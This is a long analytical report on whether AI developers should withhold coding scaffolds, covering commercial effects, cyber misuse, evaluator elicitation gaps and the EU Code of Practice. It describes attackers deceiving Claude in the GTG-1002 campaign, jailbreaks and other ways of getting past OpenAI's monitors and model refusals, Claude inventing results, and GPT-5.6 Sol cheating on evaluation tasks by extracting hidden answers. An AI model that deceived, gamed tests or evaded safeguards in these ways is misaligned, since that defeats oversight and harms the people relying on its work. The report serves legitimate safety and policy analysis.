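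The reported doubling between June and August is somewhat doubtful, but OpenCode undoubtedly grew a great deal. Y Combinator, which invested in the company behind it, says Anthropic's block accidentally contributed to this growth. The article on BestHub calls the block a catalyst, not the sole cause. OpenCode was already growing fast before January, and the number of people bookmarking it on GitHub began to rise sharply only after 21 March, ten weeks after the block.

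George Hotz, a well-known programmer, warned in January that the block would drive people to other companies' models rather than back to Claude Code, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. But Amplifying notes that Anthropic said in February that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since 1 January. The whole market was expanding, so both tools could gain users at once, and these figures don't show how many subscribers left Claude.

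Claude Code also still has many more npm downloads than OpenCode. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* lists 10.9 million weekly downloads for Codex, 8.2 million for Claude Code and 1.5 million for OpenCode. One person or automated system can account for many of these downloads. The figures also understate Claude Code's use, because Anthropic now recommends installing it in other ways.

The block affected the price of using Claude in OpenCode but not how well Claude worked there. Anthropic could have imposed the block even if it had published all of Claude Code's source code.

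Anthropic has a strong reason to want heavy users in its own product. Among employees of its business customers in the third quarter of 2026, those who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month each on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500. Amplifying took these figures from Anthropic's stock-market filing and points out that they compare the heaviest users in one group with the average of the other. They don't show that Claude Code caused the extra spending.

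OpenCode earns much less from each user. Y Combinator puts its revenue at about $40 million a year and its monthly users at 13 million, or about $3 per user per year. Many users presumably pay a model developer instead. Anthropic still earns money when they use Claude through this rival scaffold, but they can switch to another company's model without leaving OpenCode.

### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

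OpenAI threatened a much stronger form of access control in August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. It said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November, and would also withhold future models, including GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It didn't trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service because of the conduct of two companies that are now part of SpaceX. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Under its contract with Cursor, OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

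The research firm IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and would strengthen Codex. OpenAI may have been sincere in its stated concern about its terms, but cutting off Cursor would have hurt a competitor of Codex either way.

Under the plan, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that several of Cursor's most convenient features wouldn't work with a personal key because they depend on access through Cursor itself. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news-agency report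 carried by Euronext.

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access and set no new date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

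OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI didn't want to lose a popular outlet while trying to increase revenue before a stock-market listing, but nothing confirms this. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new agreement strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. SpaceX also develops the Grok models and could train them on those outputs, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the new rules address this.

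OpenAI had leverage over Cursor even though anyone could read most of Codex's code, because Cursor already had its own scaffold and needed OpenAI's models. That leverage was limited because Cursor also offered other companies' models. A model developer has much more leverage over a company that makes an outside scaffold when the company's users insist on the developer's models, and OpenAI's models were apparently not that important to Cursor's users.

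## Whether withholding scaffolds reduces misuse

Even if a private scaffold earns its developer little, withholding it for a few weeks might still prevent harm, which was the aim of the original forum proposal. The argument for doing so has four premises:

- Some harmful tasks are too hard for a model in an ordinary scaffold but possible in a very good one.
- The developer's own scaffold is the best available for those tasks.
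- People who want to misuse the model can't soon build or obtain one as good.
- The developer uses the delay to find and fix problems.

Most of the public evidence comes from computer security, where developers have documented misuse and outsiders have tried to repeat developers' results with their own scaffolds.

Suppose an attack becomes practical once the model's success rate reaches $\tau$. Withholding the developer's scaffold $s_d$ from an attacker whose best alternative is $s_p$ makes the attack impractical only if

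$$\text{score}(m,s_p) < \tau \le \text{score}(m,s_d)$$

In software repair, the two scores usually differ by a few points, so only a few tasks would fall between them. The gap could be wider for cyberattacks.

An attacker with a worse scaffold can compensate by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At a 10% success rate, 22 attempts give a 90% chance. A scaffold that doubled the rate to 20% would cut this to 11 attempts. Withholding that scaffold would therefore double the number of attempts the attacker needs, but it wouldn't stop the attack. The extra attempts would give the developer more chances to notice. If the model can't do the task at all in a plain scaffold, more attempts don't help, and withholding works much better.

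### How much scaffolds add to a released model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They sorted them into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation. They compared the techniques by "compute-equivalent gain", the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a technique improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would, its gain is 5.

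Some of the techniques had gains of 5 to 20 and cost less than 1% as much as the original training, according to Epoch AI's summary of the paper. This supports the premise that a scaffold can make a large difference, but it weakens the premise that misusers can't match the developer's scaffold, because many groups that can't afford to train a leading model could afford 1% of the cost. The estimate is from 2023, and developers have since trained many of these skills into their models, so a similar scaffold may add less today.

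More recent evidence also suggests that scaffolds matter for difficult security work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was still finding new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work, during which the scaffold had compacted the model's history many times. But OpenAI sells compaction to API customers, so an attacker with an account doesn't have to develop it.

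Results in the same document cast some doubt on whether the developer's scaffold is the best one. Irregular, a security company, ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex scaffold on three groups of attack challenges. The model solved 86% of the network attacks, 72% of the challenges on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% of those on avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, matched or beat those scores in Irregular's own scaffold, with 100%, 80% and 53%. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the comparison can't show which scaffold is better.

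### Who built the scaffold for the GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

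The attackers built most of the scaffold themselves. They used Claude Code for individual jobs and wrote the software that divided up the campaign, tracked its progress and moved it from one phase to the next. They used the public MCP standard to connect Claude to their tools, which were mostly ordinary open-source security programs. Anthropic concluded that the group's custom work went into combining existing tools rather than inventing new ones.

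If Anthropic had withheld Claude Code, the group would have had to replace one component. Open-source coding scaffolds were already available, and people who could write the rest of the system could probably have adapted one fairly quickly.

Claude's mistakes hindered the group more. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its claims. A scaffold that checked results reliably would have saved them a lot of work. A developer with an unusually good method of verifying attacks therefore has some reason to keep it private.

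The group persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by giving it tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations where appropriate.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well users organised the model's work (orchestration), rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. This is good evidence that scaffolds matter for misuse, but not that the most dangerous users depended on a scaffold only Anthropic could supply.

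### Attempts to reproduce the Mythos findings

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, but published a description of the scaffold.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple scaffold that runs Claude Code with a one-paragraph request, divides the work among many copies and has another copy check the reports. The choice of model mattered far more than the scaffold. In a test on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was repeated. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked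 Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

These results weaken the premise that harmful tasks need a strong scaffold. A sufficiently capable model can do some of them with a plain scaffold, so a developer worried about such a model has to restrict the model itself.

Several outside teams then tried to find the same vulnerabilities with models that anyone could use. Four of the teams tested models on a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, one of Anthropic's main examples.

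For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheaper models the relevant piece of code, and one of them, an open-weights model, worked out the whole flaw. All eight found an easier flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. But when Fort's company AISLE gave six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code three times each, only one recognised every time that the code was safe. A tool that raises so many false alarms would need a good scaffold, or a patient expert, to filter them out.

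*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE told the models where to look and hinted at what to look for. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a harder test, in which five models received the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability. None gave a fully correct answer about the OpenBSD flaw in eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, picking out the right function every time but making it the main finding only once.

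Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more elaborate approach. Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and had the model divide each file into sections for separate agents to examine. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the Botan security library in all three attempts. In two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL, they found useful leads but not the flaws themselves. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

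Niels Provos, a security researcher who had added the OpenBSD flaw to the code in 1998, ran the fourth test. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) is his account of testing IronCurtain, his open-source scaffold. In IronCurtain, one agent assigns work to the others and keeps a journal, so each agent can start with an empty context and read what it needs.

| Test | What the models received | Result on the OpenBSD flaw |
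|---|---|---|
| Fort | The relevant code, with no agent scaffold | One of eight models worked out the whole flaw |
| Semgrep | The whole file and a simple request | None of five models was completely correct |
| Vidoc Security | The file, divided up by a workflow in OpenCode | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 attempts, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 |
| APNIC (Provos) | The old code, first in IronCurtain and then in Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 found it in IronCurtain, and Opus 4.6 confirmed it in Claude Code with some human guidance |

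Opus 4.6 failed with Semgrep's simple request but succeeded every time in Vidoc's workflow. The two teams used different prompts and few attempts, but the contrast suggests that a good scaffold can help a model reliably solve a hard security problem it would otherwise fail. Vidoc's result also shows that a small company can build a good enough scaffold with free software.

Besides reproducing known flaws, Provos used IronCurtain to find previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. With no changes to the scaffold, GLM 5.1, whose weights are public, found an 18-year-old flaw in a software library. A typical investigation cost about $150 with Opus 4.6 and about $30 with Sonnet 4.6 or GLM 5.1. A smaller model that he tried couldn't run the workflow at all, so the choice of model still mattered.

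None of these tests shows that a public model can match Mythos Preview from start to finish. Fort and Vidoc didn't try to build complete attacks, and Provos sometimes had to help. AISLE and Vidoc also sell security systems, so both benefit from the conclusion, which Fort states directly, that the system around the model matters most. If he is right, keeping scaffolds secret could be quite valuable. But outsiders built the scaffolds that found the flaws in these tests, so the models' developers couldn't have withheld them. The only developer's scaffold involved was Claude Code, which Provos used to confirm the OpenBSD flaw and to judge how serious another was.

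### Different kinds of misuser

The table gives a rough judgement of how the premises about misusers apply to an unskilled person, a skilled criminal group and a state.

| Question | Unskilled person | Skilled criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker need a strong scaffold? | Usually, unless the model is very capable | Mainly to work faster and attack more targets | Mainly to run large campaigns |
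| Is the developer's scaffold better than the attacker's alternatives? | Perhaps, because it is easy to use | Probably only slightly | Perhaps not, if the state has built its own |
| Can the attacker build or obtain an equal? | Can download a general one, but not build a specialised one | Probably within weeks | Yes, given time and staff |
| Would a few weeks' delay help? | Somewhat | A little | Hardly |

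Withholding works best against unskilled people, who can't repair a scaffold that doesn't suit the model or tell whether its results are real. But withholding a general coding scaffold would stop few of them, because they can easily download OpenCode. Withholding a scaffold built specifically for attacks would stop more, because an unskilled person would find it hard to build one. Carlini and colleagues mention that Anthropic researchers developed scaffolds in which Mythos Preview turned vulnerabilities into exploits without human help. Anthropic can keep these private with little effect on ordinary customers, who don't need them.

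A skilled criminal group could adapt an open scaffold and pay for extra attempts, or use a leaked copy of the developer's scaffold if one appeared. A state can do all of this with more people and more patience, as GTG-1002 did.

These categories are becoming less distinct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign and one by a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. It also reports Anthropic's view that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical misuse, according to the radio station WDBO. They therefore show what some individuals can now do, but not what most misusers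 do.

### OpenAI's delayed API access

OpenAI has twice released a coding model in its own product while delaying API access and citing safety.

| Model | Available in Codex | Available through the API | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days |

The API dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the earlier model, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) said the company was "working towards safely enabling" API access in the coming weeks. OpenAI didn't think the model had reached "High" cyber capability under its safety framework, but was preparing for later models that would. A model reaches this level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

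GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. Full API access would have let customers automate the model at scale, as Goldman (2026) explained in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*.

During both delays, paying ChatGPT users could run the new model in Codex, its native scaffold, but nobody could connect it to their own scaffold through the API. This product-only access is the reverse of withholding a scaffold. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about the power of Codex, it would have opened the API first.

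Product-only access helped because OpenAI could link the model's actions to a particular account. Users had to log in to get the model's full cyber capabilities. One monitor flagged conversations about cybersecurity, and a second judged how dangerous they were. OpenAI also recorded warning signs for each account over time, so a series of suspicious requests could lead to a restriction or ban even if no single request justified one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that the company sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and let affected users regain access by verifying their identity.

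This is harder through an API, because one customer may run an application with thousands of users. OpenAI therefore lets API customers attach an identifier to each user's requests. If a customer doesn't attach identifiers and someone misuses the application, OpenAI may suspend the customer's whole organisation.

OpenAI's changelog lists no problems found or fixed during either delay, so outsiders can't tell how well OpenAI used the time. OpenAI may also have had practical reasons for launching in its own product first. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also reached the API only on 4 December 2025, after OpenAI published the model's safety documentation in November.

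OpenAI has since made its scaffold more widely available. In September 2026 it released a public beta of the Agents API, which lets customers build agents on a version of Codex that OpenAI runs.

### Restricting the model instead of the scaffold

The main restricted-access programmes of 2026 control who can use a model, or which security tasks they can use it for.

| Programme | Began | Who can take part | What they can use |
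|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | February | People who verify their identity, and companies on request | GPT-5.3-Codex for higher-risk security work |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | April | Selected companies and open-source developers | Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | August | Approved defenders | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for defensive work |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | August | Defenders with a separate approval | Models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber |

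Glasswing was the most exclusive of the access programmes. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* counted eleven organisations with access. Trusted Access for Cyber was much broader, because individuals could join by verifying their identity, and most ordinary users of GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need to join.

The Daybreak tiers fall between the two. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Daybreak Blue covers only a particular user or service, project, model and product. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical", the level above High. Before using it, customers must list the network addresses they will send requests from.

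OpenAI doesn't choose the tools or working environment of approved API customers, so an approved defender can use any scaffold, including one more powerful than Codex. If a customer's agents can take sensitive actions, OpenAI advises the customer to check each action against the authorised work and to keep records.

### What withholding costs defenders

Defenders need good scaffolds for the same reasons attackers do. In December 2025, Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, along with other coding agents, to study a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Simple requests failed. He then guided Codex through a normal defensive investigation, which within a week uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities that he reported to the React team. He might have found them with another scaffold, but it would probably have taken him longer.

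Withholding a scaffold affects a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project more than it does a state. The state can pay engineers to build a replacement, while the volunteer may just leave the code unchecked. Provos notes that the price of an investigation determines how many software libraries a defender can afford to examine in a year. If a worse scaffold doubled that price, a defender with a fixed budget could examine half as many.

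Other safeguards have drawbacks too. When Provos needed to prove how serious a flaw was, the model refused to build a working exploit. He partly got around the refusal and obtained enough evidence for a high severity rating, but the model then refused to continue. He argues that a well-resourced attacker using an unrestricted open model would not have faced these refusals. He also accepts that developers have a responsibility to weigh how much a model could help misusers against how much restricting it would hinder legitimate research.

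OpenAI's monitors also make many mistakes. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have, but 75.9% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. That percentage should be different in ordinary use, where most requests are easier to classify, but some defenders will still lose access by mistake.

### Withholding compared with monitoring and identity checks

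Withholding a scaffold has an advantage over these safeguards because it doesn't depend on recognising bad intentions. An attacker can lie to a model or pose as a legitimate researcher, but neither trick gives access to a scaffold the developer has never offered. Withholding also works from the first request, whereas monitoring may take days to detect a pattern.

Classifiers, which judge individual requests and responses, are fallible. In 1,375 hours of testing, outside experts found six ways to get past OpenAI's second monitor on all six forbidden requests they were given, and 14 more that worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, this method worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests. Each attempt on a real account would risk detection, and OpenAI relies partly on that risk to limit the damage.

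Identity checks deter casual misuse and make it harder for banned users to return. They are weaker against a state or criminal group that can obtain a convincing identity. OpenAI acknowledges that some malicious users may gain trusted access, so it continues monitoring after approval.

These methods can allow legitimate work while blocking some misuse, and the developer can adjust them as it learns. Withholding a general-purpose scaffold, by contrast, affects every customer equally. It could also make monitoring harder, because people who would have used the developer's product would build their own scaffolds instead. The developer would still receive their requests to the model, but it might not see how they fit together or what happened on the user's machine.

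A developer can avoid much of this loss by running its best scaffold on its own servers for approved users. Defenders still benefit, and the developer can monitor whole tasks and withdraw access from anyone who misuses the scaffold. This makes most sense for a scaffold specialised in dangerous work, since far fewer people need one.

None of these measures works when a user privately runs a model whose weights are public, such as the GLM 5.1 that Provos used. OpenAI expects powerful cyber capabilities to spread quickly. It says that its first safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex focused on obstructing attackers, but that supporting defenders will be more important in the medium term.

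## What external evaluators and safety researchers lose without the scaffold

Outside organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models for dangerous capabilities, and developers consider the results when choosing safeguards. If the testers have a worse scaffold than the model's users will have, they may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something dangerous. Safety researchers, who study why models behave as they do, have different problems when they can't see or control the scaffold.

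### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the amount by which a test understates a model's ability because the evaluator didn't use the best scaffold. Let $A^+$ be the set of all scaffolds in which anyone could run model $m$, including any that only its developer has, and let $s_e$ be the evaluator's scaffold. The gap is

$$E = \max_{s \in A^+} \text{score}(m,s) - \text{score}(m,s_e)$$

It is zero if the evaluator already has the best scaffold, and it can't be negative.

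Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 50% of a set of simulated network attacks. The scores below are invented.

| Scaffold | Attacks completed (%, invented) | Reaches the 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's simple loop | 38 | No |
| Evaluator's second scaffold | 43 | No |
| Developer's native scaffold | 57 | Yes |

With the simple loop, the gap is 19 points. The second scaffold cuts it to 14, but the evaluator still reports that the model is below the threshold, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. An evaluator who suspected a gap could add a safety margin to its best score. A margin of 5 points gives 48%, which is still below the threshold, while a margin of 10 gives 53%, which is above it. The margin only has to cover the 7 points between the evaluator's best score and the threshold, but without the native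 scaffold, the evaluator can't tell whether the gap is larger than that.

Evaluators who lack the native scaffold err by underestimating what the model can do. If the model had completed 55% of the attacks in the evaluator's own scaffold, the developer would have to add the extra safeguards however good the native scaffold was. A missing scaffold therefore casts much more doubt on results that suggest a model is safe than on results that suggest it is dangerous.

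In the software-repair tests described earlier, native scaffolds usually led good free ones by a few points at most. The gap can be much larger if the evaluator's scaffold is poor. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. He also cites Ndzomga's comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left their order stable. A stable order is useful for choosing between models, but evaluators who check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold need to predict the score itself.

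### How evaluators make up for a missing scaffold

Evaluators can try several scaffolds and keep the best result. METR has two general scaffolds, and in preliminary tests Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Using both protects against testing a model only in the scaffold that suits it less, but it doesn't help if all of an evaluator's scaffolds lack the same important feature. For instance, if an evaluator has five scaffolds that all discard the model's private reasoning, a model trained to keep that reasoning would score low in all five, and the evaluator could take the agreement as evidence that the scores are accurate.

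A second method is to tune one scaffold to the model. According to Starace, METR's original paper on time horizons describes two to three engineer-weeks of tuning for two of its models and lighter work on the rest. Many evaluators don't get that long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. It adds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. Even an evaluator with plenty of time doesn't know when to stop tuning, since the score may have stopped rising only because the engineers ran out of ideas.

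Evaluators can add a safety margin to allow for ideas nobody has tried, but they have to choose its size without knowing how much a private scaffold improves a model's score. A margin of 30 points would cover almost any hidden improvement, but it would also put many harmless models over the threshold, and developers would soon stop taking the results seriously.

The evaluator can also ask the developer whether it has a better scaffold or technique. Of the four methods, only this one uses what the developer knows, and it depends on the developer answering accurately and completely.

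### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI had tuned for Codex, its public scaffold. METR projected a worst case to leave a margin for error and asked OpenAI for assurances. With its own scaffold, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Codex and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction both seemed to do worse, and the estimate for Codex was under an hour. METR couldn't run all three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it suspected that Codex suited somewhat different work. Still, this is some evidence that evaluators lost nothing by using METR's scaffold instead of Codex.

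METR couldn't rule out that OpenAI had a better scaffold internally, so it sent the company a checklist of questions on 5 November. OpenAI answered the most important ones five days later. According to METR's summary, OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance" and knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

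The word "drastically" is vague enough that an internal tool that lengthened the time horizon by 30% might not count, and "known" excludes any technique that OpenAI's staff hadn't measured. A developer can also give a wrong answer in good faith. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, its follow-up questions helped Anthropic discover a miscommunication among its staff about how its training might affect the reliability of monitoring a model's reasoning.

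For this model, though, the loose wording probably did little harm. METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, after six more months of progress. It considered even 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. A hidden scaffold would have had to lengthen the projected horizon by about half just to reach 20 hours. A model much closer to the danger level would need a stricter assurance, because a modest improvement might be enough to change the conclusion.

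On 12 November, only two days before METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR's scaffold also had to use more tokens for each action than before, because OpenAI's interface lacked a setting for requesting several outputs at once. METR compensated by raising the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest up to then.

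OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before it could be published. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only what depended on access that had since become public, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

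These terms would matter more if an evaluator tested a private scaffold. The most important finding would then depend on non-public information, and the developer could stop the evaluator from publishing it.

### What evaluators received in 2026

In May, OpenAI announced that it was giving outside evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) also asks anyone testing capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, as a "common floor". OpenAI's reason is that a scaffold can determine whether a capability appears at all. On OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks, GPT-5.5 did better in a scaffold that used compaction, so a test without compaction would have understated the model's ability.

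A baseline in Codex is sensible because many users will run the model that way, but it can't replace the evaluator's own scaffold, as METR's result with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. The Codex scaffold is also open source, so running a baseline in it doesn't give evaluators access to anything private. OpenAI's elicitation guidance might, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it more than before: the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide for setting up Codex. METR ran its time-horizon tasks in ReAct, and the choice of scaffold accounted for only a small part of the uncertainty in the results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

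| How METR counted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond others. A better scaffold wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating, and nobody could have detected an elicitation gap of a few hours in results this uncertain.

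OpenAI's playbook also describes a simulated cyberattack in which the UK AISI raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should report such a result as performance with a given scaffold and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation got a similar result in its test of GPT-5.3-Codex, described earlier.

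In the other test, the UK AISI looked for ways around GPT-5.5's safeguards. It used Codex to build a custom scaffold that inserted a jailbreak and kept it in place from one exchange to the next. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A well-staffed evaluator can therefore build a strong scaffold for a specific purpose, and may not need the developer's for this kind of test.

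Some evaluators have also had access to models before they went on sale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with raw reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The report assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. The scaffolds that matter most for that risk are the ones the companies' own staff use, whether or not the companies sell them.

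This access depends largely on companies' goodwill. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies provide the access and tokens it needs, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. An appendix to that chapter covers model testing.

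The appendix requires companies that sign the Code to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and to minimise the risk of underestimating the model, for instance by adapting the scaffolding and tools. The tests must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)".

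The first of these duties doesn't clearly cover a private scaffold, because a developer could argue that tests of misuse can leave out a tool criminals can't obtain. The second is harder to avoid. The expected use context includes products that the developer plans or is considering, and the Code defines "use" as use by the company itself or by others. On a natural reading, a scaffold that only the developer's staff use is part of that context, which the tests have to match.

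Companies must normally also have independent outsiders test the model, and give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Adequate time is usually "at least 20 business days", much longer than the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Access includes, as appropriate, the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The information includes the system prompt and past test results.

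These lists of what outsiders should receive don't include scaffolds. But the outsiders must test under the same appendix, including its rule on equivalent scaffolding, and they can hardly follow that rule without the developer's scaffold or a good imitation. They therefore have a reasonable argument for access, although the Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to provide the scaffold.

Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code less strictly. They match a level of access for outside evaluators to each of the three standards the Code uses to define "appropriate" measures: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

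| Proposed level | Standard in the Code | What evaluators learn about the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | The system prompt, and which permissions, tools and scaffolds the model has |
| AL2 | State of the art | Also the non-public settings for tools and data, and settings such as sampling |
| AL3 | More innovative | Also how the scaffold works, including how it builds prompts and manages the loop |

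On this interpretation, a developer can meet the first two levels without explaining how its scaffold works. But the researchers proposed these levels, and no regulator has to accept them. The levels also concern what evaluators know about the scaffold, and an evaluator could measure what the scaffold adds without that knowledge by running a closed copy.

The Code also exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty.

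### What changes for safety researchers

Many safety researchers want to know how often a model deceives its users, cheats or ignores instructions, and why. To repeat an earlier study, they need the same model in the same scaffold. Suppose an agent in a hosted scaffold deletes failing tests in 12 of 100 runs in March and in 3 of 100 in June. The developer may have improved the model, added a warning to the hidden prompt or changed how the scaffold reports failures. Researchers who can keep the same version of the model but not of the scaffold can't tell which of these changes caused the drop. If the scaffold runs on their own computers, they can reinstall the March version and run the study again.

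The same problem arises when researchers try to find the cause of bad behaviour. METR thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, along with the model's own tendencies. A prompt that tells an agent to keep working until every test passes might well encourage it to tamper with a test. To check, researchers can run the model in a second scaffold or remove only that instruction. If the original scaffold is private, they can still try a second one but can't remove the instruction, so they may learn that the scaffold matters without learning which part of it does.

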